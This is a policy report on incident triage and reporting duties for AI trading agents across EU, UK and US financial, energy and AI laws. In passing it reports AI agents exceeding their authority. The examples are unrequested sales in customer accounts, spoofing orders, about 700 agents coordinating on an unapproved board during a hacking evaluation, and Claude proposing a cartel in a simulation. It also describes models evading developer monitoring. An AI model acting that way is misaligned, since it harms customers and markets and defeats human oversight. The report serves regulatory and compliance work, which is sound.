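The most serious feature of an event should set its level. If the firm averaged the features, a tiny loss could hide that an agent had defeated a control. The initial level is provisional because the same action by other agents can raise it. One unrequested sale of €4,000 is level 2, but 400 such sales are level 3 or above.

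The search should start with agents that share the first agent's model, system prompt or tools. The Hugging Face attack shows how far a problem can spread. Infosecurity Magazine reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board. Roughly 700 of them went on to take part in the attack. A reviewer who studied only one of the 700 would have badly misjudged the event, although it took place in an evaluation of hacking skills and customers' agents may rarely be able to reach one another.

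The agencies also recommend pausing similar agents. But if dealers all pause their quoting agents at once, sellers could be left without buyers, as in FMSB's bond example. A dealer should have people ready to quote in the agents' place, and should warn the trading venue if it has to stop quoting.

Firms can use a severity grid to decide who handles an event and how fast, but not to decide whether the law requires a report. EU firms must report suspected attempts at market manipulation as well as successful ones, so a small spoofing order that fooled nobody can still require a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR).

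### When the legal clock starts

Reporting deadlines start at different moments. Suppose a broker's AI agent places and cancels large buy orders on Monday 2 March. The surveillance software raises an alert on Tuesday. On Thursday a reviewer sees that each cancelled order helped a sale, and on Monday 16 March a committee formally concludes that the trading was suspicious.

| Starting point | Date in the example | Duties that use it |
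|---|---|---|
| The event | 2 March | EU reports of completed trades |
| The alert | 3 March | None of the main duties to report suspicions or incidents |
| Awareness | 5 March | EU and UK STORs, from reasonable suspicion; California's law on advanced AI developers, from discovery |
| The conclusion | 16 March | US SARs, once a review finds the activity suspicious; US-listed companies' disclosures of cyber incidents, once they judge an incident material |

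Under the US rule on suspicious activity reports, a review can postpone the duty to report. The filing period starts at the "initial detection" of facts that may justify a report. According to guidance for US bank examiners, that is when a review finds the activity suspicious, rather than when monitoring software flags it. The guidance urges banks to review quickly, but a committee that meets every two weeks can still add 11 days without missing a deadline.

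Lawmakers have tried to limit this. The SEC requires listed companies to judge whether a cyber incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after they discover it. The EU's rules on computer failures at financial firms set one reporting deadline that runs from when the firm classifies an incident as major, and an outer limit that runs from when the firm becomes aware of it. The broker in the example would already be late in filing a STOR on 16 March, because it had good grounds for suspicion on 5 March.

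If a second AI model reviews a trading agent's record and writes that its orders look like spoofing, a regulator could argue that the firm had the suspicion from that moment, even if no person had read the note. It is unclear how a court would treat this argument. A firm can reduce the risk by sending such notes straight to a named person.

According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI said it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. A complete account is more useful to a regulator than a partial one, but Services Australia could have started checking its portal during the 29 days before OpenAI's email with little more than the date and the address of the affected server.

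The simplest remedy is to report without waiting for the investigation to finish. A firm could require its reviewers to escalate or close any level 3 alert within one working day, and to send what they know once a trigger applies, noting any open questions. It should also record the date of each stage. EU firms that report a suspicious order long after it happened must explain the delay, and these dates make that much easier.

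### Who decides

The team that runs an agent knows it best and has the most to lose from a report. The team may have chosen the model, promised savings and earned bonuses from the agent's trades, and a report could leave it without the agent for weeks. These interests can make an innocent explanation more convincing, even to honest team members. The team should supply evidence and explain the system, while compliance staff decide whether to report.

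EU rules already require investment firms to have an independent compliance function. Its staff must take no part in the services they monitor, though some small firms are exempt from this requirement. Compliance staff may lean toward reporting, because a missed report can end a career while a needless one rarely does them any harm. At a session described in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era*, an analyst from the research company Gartner recommended including lawyers, compliance, HR, and the model's and business's owners in triage. These are good people to consult, but a group of five can argue until a deadline passes, so one person needs the final say.

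That person should be a named senior manager. The UK requires banks and brokers to assign responsibility for compliance to a particular individual, whom regulators can penalise for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. That manager therefore has a strong reason to read the file. The head of the trading desk shouldn't decide alone to restart an agent. The agencies advise restarting one only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and the National Law Review adds that the firm should document the risk it has accepted.

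Outside investigators are worth bringing in when senior managers themselves approved the agent, or when the public will doubt the firm's account. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack. This arrangement is limited because the investigators depend on the company for access and records. A firm can make their findings more credible by agreeing in advance that they may publish without its approval.

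A decision not to report also needs a record. EU firms must keep their analysis of suspicious orders, and their reasons for submitting a STOR or not, for five years. A useful note includes the decision-maker's name, the evidence, the innocent explanation and what would reopen the case, because "Reviewed, no concerns" would be almost useless to a regulator. Part of such a note might read: "The agent cancelled 14 orders after the exchange announced a trading halt. It held no position on the other side. Reopen if it cancels a similar series without a halt."

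### What legal privilege does to the record

Legal privilege lets a firm withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. US courts also protect material a firm prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Because the federal practices do not address privilege, the National Law Review advises firms to run investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This protects frank advice, but it can discourage people from writing down what went wrong.

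Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed more than 60 people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* and found that lawyers who managed the response to a data breach often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could read the findings. A trading firm that did the same might protect itself in court but leave its engineers unable to repair the agent.

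A lawyer's involvement does not guarantee secrecy. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege covers what employees tell a company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside company's report on a data breach, even though lawyers had directed the work, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report anyway.

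A firm can keep one file for the facts and another for its lawyers' advice on liability. The factual file contains the orders, logs, times, causes and repairs. Engineers write it as part of their normal work, and the firm expects a regulator to read it. This file may help someone sue the firm, but without it the firm can hardly write an accurate report or show that it fixed the problem.

### What deployer and developer must tell each other

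A deployer may think its agent made a one-off mistake when the developer has seen the same mistake at 30 other customers. The developer may not know that an output it considers harmless led to €2 million of unwanted trades. Each needs to warn the other without waiting to finish its own review.

Little law requires this for trading agents. The EU AI Act obliges deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider immediately of a serious incident, but trading isn't on its high-risk list. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) names the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as a subject for future work. For now, the duties have to come from the contract, which should cover at least the following:

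- **Events.** Each side reports control incidents, near-misses and suspected attacks. The developer also reports faults it finds in the same model at other customers, without naming them.
- **Time.** The period runs from discovery. A deployer with 72 hours to report can't use an answer that the developer may send after five working days.
- **Contacts.** Each side names a person who is on duty at all hours. OpenAI's email to a public inbox in Australia shows why.
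- **Evidence.** The developer preserves prompts, outputs, tool calls and version details on request, and keeps the old model available for replays.
- **Authorities.** No confidentiality clause prevents either side from reporting to a regulator or answering its questions.

The duty to notify also needs an exception. A firm that files a STOR or a SAR generally must not tell the person it concerns, who may be the customer whose agent placed the orders. The deployer can tell the developer that an agent behaved oddly and ask for its logs without mentioning a report. It should remove clients' names and pending orders from anything it sends, because details of a large unexecuted order could be inside information.

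Retail customers can't negotiate for an emergency contact or log preservation. When a customer connects an outside agent to her brokerage account, she usually accepts the developer's standard terms, and the broker may have no contract with the developer at all. The broker could require developers to provide an emergency contact and promise to preserve logs before their agents can connect to its platform.

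## What financial and energy firms must already report

None of the main reporting duties for financial and energy firms mentions AI agents. When an agent does something unusual, the firm must decide whether the event falls under a duty that lawmakers wrote with people and ordinary software in mind. Some duties apply when market abuse or crime is suspected, others when a computer system fails, and a few because of the firm's own conduct, so one bad order can fall under several duties or none.

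### Suspicious orders in the EU and the UK

A trading agent's actions are most likely to fall under the duty to file a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). Article 16 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), known as the Market Abuse Regulation, sets out this duty. Anyone who professionally arranges or executes transactions must notify the national regulator "without delay" once they reasonably suspect insider dealing, market manipulation or an attempt at either. Trading venues have a parallel duty. The UK kept the article when it left the EU, and firms there report to the FCA.

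According to HSF Kramer's *Suspicious transaction and order reporting* (2016), the duty covers brokers, fund managers and companies that trade professionally with their own money, such as energy traders. It applies to any financial instrument, on or off an exchange, and to orders that the trader later changed or cancelled. A retail customer who connects an agent to her account doesn't have this duty, because she doesn't trade professionally. The agent's developer normally doesn't have it either, but her broker still has to monitor her orders and report any that look abusive.

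EU law doesn't require intent for manipulation, so an agent's orders can be as suspicious as a trader's. A firm would have to file a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) if its agent placed large buy orders to raise the price before selling 50,000 shares. A bank would also have to file one if its agent bought shares after reading about a merger in the bank's email. But a firm wouldn't have to file one if its agent sold a customer's shares when she had asked only for a warning, even if the agent did the same in 400 accounts, because a small sale at a fair price doesn't mislead anyone.

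A faulty agent that sends the same order four times is a harder case. The extra orders may give other traders a false impression of demand, which can be manipulation even if nobody intended it. But the firm may already have traced the repeats to a lost confirmation and seen that they barely moved the price. A cautious firm would report the orders if they were large, and otherwise record why it didn't.

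The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/957* (2016) sets out how a firm gets from an alert to a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). Firms must judge each case on its facts, as quickly as they can, rather than report every order that triggers an alert. They may not hold back a report to add further suspicious orders to it. If an agent places the same kind of suspicious orders every morning, the firm reports the first series right away and reports later ones as they occur.

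The regulation also requires "an appropriate level of human analysis" in finding suspicious orders. Software may raise the alerts, and a firm may pay another company to run that software if the firm keeps enough expertise to judge the results. A second AI model can therefore read an agent's record and draft the STOR. The regulation doesn't define "appropriate", so it is less clear whether the model may close alerts that no person sees. A firm whose staff read a random sample of the closed alerts is in a much better position than one that relies on the model alone.

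Each firm that handles an order has to decide for itself whether to report it. If an asset manager's agent sends a suspicious order through a broker to an exchange, all three firms must assess it, and regulators may receive three suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) about one order. This duplication is useful when agents are involved, because each firm holds different evidence.

### Suspicious activity in the United States

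US brokers have no exact equivalent of the STOR. Their main suspicion-based duty is the suspicious activity report (SAR), which they send to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. The rule, in eCFR's *Reports by brokers or dealers in securities of suspicious transactions*, applies to transactions of at least $5,000, alone or added together. The broker must file if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

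- The money comes from crime, or someone is trying to hide where it comes from.
- Someone has arranged the transaction to evade anti-money-laundering rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the broker can find no reasonable explanation.
- Someone is using the broker to facilitate a crime.

A misbehaving agent's trading can fairly be described as unexplained and out of character. Suppose a customer who buys one index fund a month suddenly makes 300 trades overnight. Her broker investigates and learns that she connected an agent the day before. The broker now has a reasonable explanation for the trades, so its duty to report them may disappear even though the agent is out of control. Suspicious activity reports (SARs) are meant to help find criminals, so a broker that finds a malfunction instead has little reason to file one.

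Spoofing by an agent again raises the problem of intent, because the customer may not have known what her agent was doing. The broker needs only "reason to suspect" a crime, not proof, and it can't rule out that she told the agent to spoof. If the broker doubts that it must report, it may still voluntarily report any possible violation of law.

The broker has 30 days from "initial detection" to file, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In the triage example, a US broker that counted from the committee's conclusion on 16 March would have until 15 April, and the agent could have traded for another month by then. For urgent violations such as ongoing money laundering, the broker must also phone law enforcement, but calling the SEC is optional.

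Some agents' trades will never be reported to FinCEN. A broker need not file a SAR about a breach of securities law by itself or its staff if it properly reports the breach to the SEC or a self-regulatory body such as FINRA. When several brokers handle the same transaction, one complete report is enough for all of them. Many asset managers have no SAR duty yet, because FinCEN has delayed the rule for registered investment advisers until 1 January 2028. Until then, if such a manager's agent trades suspiciously, the duty to report falls on the manager's broker, which has not seen the agent's instructions.

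### Suspicious energy trades

REMIT is the EU's market abuse law for wholesale electricity and gas. Its reporting duty, Article 15, resembles the STOR rule. Under the current text in Better Regulation's *Article 15 Obligations of persons professionally arranging or executing transactions*, a firm that reasonably suspects a breach must notify both the national energy regulator and ACER, the EU's energy agency. It must do so "without further delay" and at most four weeks after it becomes aware of the suspicious event.

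Energy exchanges and brokers have had this duty for years. Since November 2024 it has also applied to certain firms that execute trades, so a power company may have to report orders placed by its own trading agent. Under the UK version, firms report only to the national regulator, and Better Regulation's UK text has no four-week limit.

An agent's orders can easily meet the definition of manipulation. A 2024 European Union amendment to REMIT covers any order that gives, "or is likely to give", false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. As in stock market rules, this part of the definition doesn't refer to intent.

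Automated trading is already normal in these markets. On EPEX, one of Europe's largest power exchanges, automated systems accounted for 44% of the volume traded in 2020 and 70% in 2024, according to EPEX figures cited in ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026). Most of these systems are probably conventional algorithms rather than agents built on language models, but they show what automated abuse can look like.

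In 2024 the Spanish regulator penalised three companies for using bots to flood the country's intraday power market with orders. Most of the orders were allegedly not genuine and lacked details that the exchange needed to accept them. At the time, the exchange processed orders in the sequence they arrived. According to the regulator, the companies wanted to slow the exchange's computers so that when more capacity to France became available, their real sell orders would be first in the queue and could match with the most profitable bids. The companies could appeal.

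In this case people allegedly chose the strategy, but an agent that learned by trial and error could find it too, much as the AFM describes for spoofing in shares. The case also shows that an exchange is likely to notice such activity. This one had seen disruptive traffic by April 2022 and issued new instructions for bots, months before the period for which the regulator penalised the companies.

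### When systems fail

Other duties apply when a computer system fails, whether or not anyone suspects abuse. In the EU, the main one comes from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Since January 2025, it has required banks, brokers, fund managers, exchanges and most other financial firms to report every major technology incident to their national regulator.

A reportable incident under DORA must be unplanned, compromise the security of the firm's systems, and harm its data or services. To count as major, it must affect critical services and either involve a malicious intrusion that could lead to data losses or cross at least two of six thresholds. These concern the clients and transactions affected, the duration, the countries involved, lost or corrupted data, the cost, and damage to the firm's reputation. For example, an incident crosses the client threshold if it affects more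 than 100,000 clients, the duration threshold if a critical service is down for more than two hours, and the cost threshold if it costs the firm more than €100,000.

Suppose a bug makes a broker's agents send orders in a loop, and the broker takes its trading app offline for three hours to stop them. If the app has 150,000 customers, the outage crosses the thresholds for clients and duration, so it is very likely a major incident. The broker must send a first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. A fuller report is due 72 hours after that notification, and a final report within a month after the fuller one.

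DORA is much better suited to agents that break something than to agents that work smoothly towards the wrong end. If the agents place spoofing orders for a week while the app works perfectly, the broker probably has nothing to report under DORA, because no service failed and nobody's data changed. It is also uncertain whether an agent "compromises the security" of a system when it uses a permission that the firm gave it.

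The newest UK rules on operational incidents have a similar limitation. The FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Bank of England proposed them in December 2024, and they take effect in March 2027. An operational incident is an event that disrupts a firm's operations and thereby interrupts a service to people outside the firm or affects their data. A firm must report any incident that could cause intolerable harm to consumers, threaten the firm's safety, or damage the stability or integrity of the financial system. The authorities expect the first report within about 24 hours. These thresholds depend more on the firm's judgement than DORA's do, so a firm could reasonably report an agent that disrupts a market without crashing any computer.

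In the US, Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) requires exchanges, clearing agencies, large alternative trading venues and a few other central institutions to tell the SEC when one of their key systems has a disruption or intrusion, or doesn't operate as the law or the institution's own rules require. The institution must notify the SEC immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours, but it can report disruptions and intrusions with little or no impact quarterly instead.

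Regulation SCI exempts ordinary brokers, so if Knight Capital's failure happened today, the rule would not require a report unless the failure also disrupted an exchange. In 2023 the SEC proposed to include the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The exemption leaves a large gap in reporting on AI agents, because brokers and their customers are the ones who run them.

Under Articles 31 and 54 of the MiFID II directive, EU trading venues must also immediately tell the regulator about disorderly trading, system disruptions and significant breaches of their rules. This duty is the most likely to produce a report on the combined effects of several agents, because the venue doesn't have to suspect any one firm of wrongdoing. For example, two dealers' agents might stop quoting a bond at the same moment.

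But the venue has to notice the event, and the event has to be serious enough. One official sign of disorderly trading is interference with price setting "over a significant period of time", so a five-minute crash may not qualify. Many bonds also trade directly between dealers, where no venue sees the quotes disappear.

### When the regulator would want to know

FINRA's Rule 4530 requires a US broker to report to FINRA within 30 days of concluding that it, or a person associated with it, has broken a securities rule or a similar rule. The deadline also applies if the broker reasonably should have reached that conclusion, so it can't avoid reporting by refusing to decide. FINRA limits this part of the rule to violations that have a widespread impact, or that come from a material failure of the firm's systems or practices involving many customers, multiple errors or a lot of money.

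An agent is software and can't be an "associated person", so the duty to report depends on whether the broker has broken a rule. Suppose a broker supplies its own agent to customers, and the agent sells shares in 400 accounts without authority. The broker may well have failed to supervise its systems, and the number of customers makes the failure serious. If each customer had instead connected an outside agent, the broker could argue that it only carried out the orders it received. FINRA might not get a report in that case, even though the customers would have lost the same money.

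The UK has a much broader duty. Principle 11 of the FCA's rulebook requires firms to disclose anything about themselves that the FCA would reasonably expect to know. More detailed rules require immediate notice of certain matters, including anything that could seriously harm customers or the firm's reputation. The duty also covers matters that may arise in the foreseeable future. Senior managers have a similar duty, so a manager who closes a serious case without telling the FCA takes a personal risk.

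Regulators do enforce this duty. In 2010 the FCA's predecessor fined Goldman Sachs's London arm £17.5 million, partly because the bank had not told the regulator about a US fraud investigation.

Principle 11 could cover nearly every serious agent event in the earlier sections, including the 400 unrequested sales, a near-miss that defeated two controls, or an agent that the firm shut down in a hurry. But it is vague, so a compliance officer has to guess what the FCA expects to know about agents, and two reasonable officers could guess differently. The FCA could solve much of this by publishing a list of examples, which would not require a new law.

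### The duties side by side

| Duty | Trigger | First report due | Recipient | Who must report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOR (EU and UK) | Reasonable suspicion of insider dealing, manipulation or an attempt | Without delay | National markets regulator; the FCA in the UK | Brokers, fund managers, professional traders and venues |
| SAR (US brokers) | Reason to suspect crime, evasion or an unexplained transaction, from $5,000 | 30 days after initial detection; 60 if there is no suspect | FinCEN | Brokers; investment advisers from 2028 |
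| REMIT Article 15 (EU) | Reasonable suspicion of abuse in wholesale energy | Without further delay; at most four weeks after awareness | ACER and the national energy regulator | Energy exchanges, brokers and some traders |
| DORA (EU) | Major technology incident | 4 hours after classification; at most 24 hours after awareness | National financial regulator | Most financial firms |
| Operational incident rules (UK, from March 2027) | Disruption that threatens consumers, the firm or the financial system | About 24 hours | FCA, PRA or Bank of England | Financial firms |
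| Regulation SCI (US) | Disruption, intrusion or compliance fault in a key system | Immediately; in writing within 24 hours | SEC | Exchanges, clearing agencies and large alternative venues |
| MiFID II Articles 31 and 54 (EU) | Disorderly trading, system disruption or a significant rule breach | Immediately | National markets regulator | Trading venues |
| FINRA Rule 4530 (US) | The broker concludes, or should have, that it seriously broke a rule | 30 days | FINRA | Brokers |
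| Principle 11 (UK) | Anything the FCA would reasonably expect to know | Immediately for serious matters | FCA | Firms the FCA regulates |

One event can trigger several of these reporting deadlines. If a UK broker's own AI agents manipulated a share price and the broker had to shut down its app, it might have to send the FCA a STOR and a notice under Principle 11, and from March 2027 an incident report as well. The STOR would cover the orders, the notice would cover the firm's controls, and the incident report would cover the app. Because these might go to different teams, the broker should put the same reference number on all three so that the FCA can connect them.

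These duties rarely apply to testing. A bank that tests an agent in a simulated market has placed no real orders and interrupted no service, however badly the agent behaves. If the agent gets out of the simulation and sends a real order, that order is subject to the same duties as any other. In a September 2026 explainer, CNA similarly concludes that under US law in general, a company that finds alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it if there is no data breach, no harm to investors or consumers, and no industry-specific rule.

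### How many reports the authorities receive

The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, about 15 per trading day. Insider dealing accounted for 3,124 of them and manipulation for only 679, although most of an agent's odd orders would fall under manipulation. About 90% of the reports concerned shares. In commodities, though, 163 of 187 reports were about manipulation. A-Team Insight's *ACA Insights from FCA 2024 STORS Report (Insider Dealing Dominates)* gives a higher total of 4,528 for 2024, but the figures alone can't show whether abuse or reporting fell.

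Firms can also send the FCA a "market observation" about trading they have noticed but have no duty to report. Financial Institutions News (2026) counts 302 of these in 2025, nearly 200 of them about manipulation. This channel would suit reports of an agent's strange but apparently lawful trading.

Energy reports are less common, but their number is growing. According to ACER's *National regulatory authorities' activities related to suspicious transactions and order reports* (2026), exchanges and brokers filed 204 in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Part of the rise came from firms still adapting to new duties, which sent many reports about others failing to publish inside information. The count excludes firms that only execute trades, so it probably contains few reports by companies about their own algorithms.

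ACER rated 98% of the energy reports as good or fair, but national regulators had taken only 22% of the resulting cases past a first review by the end of January 2026. Some regulators told ACER they lacked staff or adequate computer systems. One regulator opened proceedings against a firm for failing to report. ACER also screened more than 14,000 alerts for possible abuse that year, so the authorities don't depend only on reports from firms.

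SARs are far more numerous. FinCEN received about 4.6 million in fiscal 2023 from all the industries that file them, of which brokers are a small part. Regulators can search that many reports for a name or an account, but they can't read them all closely.

If firms had to report every odd action by an agent, regulators could receive too many reports to read. The large broker in the detection example had a hypothetical 20 reportable actions a day, or 5,000 a year. At that rate, one broker would file more reports than the FCA now receives as STORs from the whole UK market. A new duty would need a fairly high threshold, or a way to combine similar events in one report.

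The published totals do not separate orders placed by AI agents from orders placed by people, so readers cannot tell how many reports about AI agents regulators have received, if any.

### Whether the report has to mention the agent

The FCA and FINRA both hold that their existing rules cover AI. The FCA said in 2025 that it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, such as those on firms' duties to retail customers and the accountability of senior managers. Ruppert of FINRA writes that FINRA's rules are meant to be "technology neutral" and continue to apply when firms use generative AI. He warns that agents may act beyond what their users intended, but his article creates no new requirements.

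There is a good case for this approach. A misleading order does the same harm whether a trader, a simple algorithm or an agent sent it, and a rule written for today's agents could be out of date within a year. Firms also know the current forms and deadlines. But the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee complained in January 2026 that the authorities were taking a "wait-and-see" approach that could expose consumers and the financial system to serious harm.

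No rule in the table expressly requires a firm to say that an AI agent was involved. The STOR template, for example, has a space for "the person that actually placed the order" and a section for the suspected person's name, date of birth and job, but no field for an algorithm or an agent. If a customer's agent spoofs the market while she sleeps, the broker has to enter her as the suspect. A regulator who reads only the set fields would see a retail customer who appears to have manipulated shares herself.

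A broker can correct this impression in the free text. The broker must explain why the orders are suspicious, taking into account all the information it has, so a STOR that leaves out an agent the broker knows about is poor and arguably defective. But a regulator can't easily count or compare free-text entries. One firm may write "AI agent", another "automated tool" and a third "third-party API", so a search for agents that share a model would miss most of them.

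Energy regulators will soon have somewhat better data. From 29 October 2027, the routine records of energy trades that firms send to ACER will include a code for the algorithm that placed the order or concluded the trade. Like the code used in EU share trading, it won't show whether the algorithm is an AI agent. Since 2024, companies that use algorithms in these energy markets have also had to tell the authorities that they do.

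FinCEN has already used a simpler solution for another AI problem. In November 2024 it asked banks and other firms to put the phrase "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in a particular field of any SAR about suspected deepfake fraud, so that its analysts could find all such reports with one search. The FCA, FinCEN and ACER could each choose a phrase for AI agents now, without changing a law or a form. Brokers would still leave out agents they didn't know about, but regulators would at least have a first count.

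### Markets with no duty to report

Most markets have no equivalent of the suspicious transaction and order report (STOR). An online shop generally has no duty to tell a regulator if its pricing agent doubles the price of torches during a power cut, or if that agent and a rival's both settle on high prices. The website on which the shops compete generally has no such duty either, although it may see all their prices.

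Competition authorities rely on confessions instead. Under a leniency programme, the first member of a cartel to report it can escape fines completely, while later ones get smaller reductions. In the EU, the next company to bring useful evidence can have its fine cut by 30% to 50%, and the one after that by 20% to 30%. The aim is to make each member afraid that another will confess first. Since 2022, the US has also required companies to report a cartel promptly after discovering it to qualify for leniency.

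Leniency has worked in a case involving pricing software. Two British poster sellers, Trod and GB eye, agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's UK site and used repricing software to keep to the agreement. GB eye reported the cartel and paid no fine. In 2016 the UK's competition authority fined Trod £163,371.

That case involved an agreement between people, so there was something to confess. There probably would be too if an agent wrote to a competitor to propose a cartel, as Claude did in the vending-machine simulation, and the competitor accepted. The shop that found the messages first would have a strong reason to report them, and if a shop never reads its agent's emails, the other shop could report first.

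When two agents collude tacitly, their owners gain nothing from leniency, because they don't expect a fine. Reporting might hurt them, since an authority could start an investigation and customers could ask for their money back. A shop that notices unusually high profits from its agent therefore has a commercial incentive to keep quiet.

Since 2013, petrol stations in Germany have had to report every price change to a unit of the competition authority within minutes, whatever the reason for it, so reporting does not depend on anyone suspecting or admitting wrongdoing. Assad and colleagues used price data of this kind to study pricing algorithms, but the stations did not have to report which software set their prices.

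## What AI laws require, and how they compare with financial rules

A firm that runs a trading agent will rarely have to file a report under an AI law. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for uses it classes as high-risk, which don't include trading, and another for companies that develop the most capable models. California, New York and Illinois also put their reporting duties on developers. These laws mostly require a report only after serious harm, while a broker must report a reasonable suspicion under financial rules.

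### The EU rule for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report any "serious incident" to a national authority. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, under which an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
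- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have complained that many of these terms are vague. The European Commission's 2025 draft guidance gives "unexpected behaviors" as an example of an incident or malfunction, according to the law firm Hunton. An agent's uninstructed action could therefore count, but only if one of the listed harms followed. Under the draft, permanence is a factor in judging damage to property, according to Taylor Wessing (2025). That test suits physical damage better than trading losses, and it is unclear whether a trading loss is harm to property at all.

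The provider must report as soon as it finds that its system caused the incident or probably did, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". The law firm Freshfields describes a widespread infringement as a cross-border breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, collective interests. If the deployer learned of the incident first, the count can start on that date, which leaves the provider less time to report if the deployer is slow to tell it.

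A provider may file an incomplete first report if a full one follows. It must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. It could switch off a faulty agent at once, but should keep the agent's old prompt and settings. A provider that fails to report risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins.

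Under Article 26(5), the deployer's main duty is to pass on what it learns. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the authority. It must also warn them before any harm occurs if it has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, stresses that this duty to warn early applies to all deployers of high-risk systems, public or private.

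None of this applies to an ordinary trading agent, but an agent can become high-risk if its owner uses it for something else. The Act's list of high-risk uses would cover a bank's agent that decides who qualifies for a loan. It would also cover an agent that runs safety controls for an electricity grid, but not one that only sells the electricity.

Even for listed uses, a provider that already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws only has to report breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73 of the AI Act. A bank would probably qualify because of DORA, the EU's law on technology failures at financial firms. If the bank built a loan agent that rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, it would have to report this under the AI Act, but if the agent stopped working for a day, the bank would only need to check whether DORA required a report.

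The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until these duties take effect, Article 73 applies to practically nothing.

### The EU rule for the most capable models

Article 55, which is already in force, covers developers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. The developer must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The definition of a serious incident is the same as for high-risk systems.

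The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" allows. The Commission's Code of Practice does, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists its deadlines:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

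The developer may leave gaps in its first report if it notes them, and must send updates every four weeks while the incident remains open. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

The five-day category is the important one for AI agents because the Act doesn't list cybersecurity breaches among its harms. Companies that signed the Code have promised to report such breaches. A company that didn't sign could argue that it must report an intrusion only if the intrusion caused a listed harm. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding.

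Suppose a customer's trading agent runs on Claude and manipulates a share price. Anthropic would have to report this under Article 55 of the AI Act only if the manipulation caused serious harm to property or another listed harm. Anthropic would probably not know about it, and the Act doesn't oblige the customer or her broker to tell Anthropic.

### Three US state laws

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU figure. The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also send reports to the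 Office.

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

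A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

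An agent in financial markets would almost never meet this definition. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million to its faulty software in 2012, less than half the $1 billion in damage the definition requires. SB 53 also excludes any loss in the value of shares. If an agent escaped its user's control and started a stock market crash that wiped out $50 billion in share value, none of that loss would count.

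New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which both take effect at the start of 2027, also apply to developers and cut the deadline to 72 hours. According to Fischer and Presta, their definition of an incident is essentially the same as California's. The shorter deadline won't apply to events outside that definition.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but only if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Such a fine is small for a company that size, and the damage to its reputation if officials found that it had hidden an incident would probably deter it more.

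### The White House demand and the bills in Congress

The federal government went further on 9 October 2026, though only in a statement. The statement came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had announced five days earlier. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published it in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. Anthropic had just told the task force about past incidents, including the visa forms. The task force demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and help the affected organisations prevent a repeat, a process it called "not optional".

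The statement doesn't define an incident or name a penalty. Nor does it cite a statute. It refers to the government's responsibility for national security and to a "memorandum of understanding" with leading laboratories, which is probably the accord that six companies signed in September. Signing that accord was voluntary, and it seems to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*

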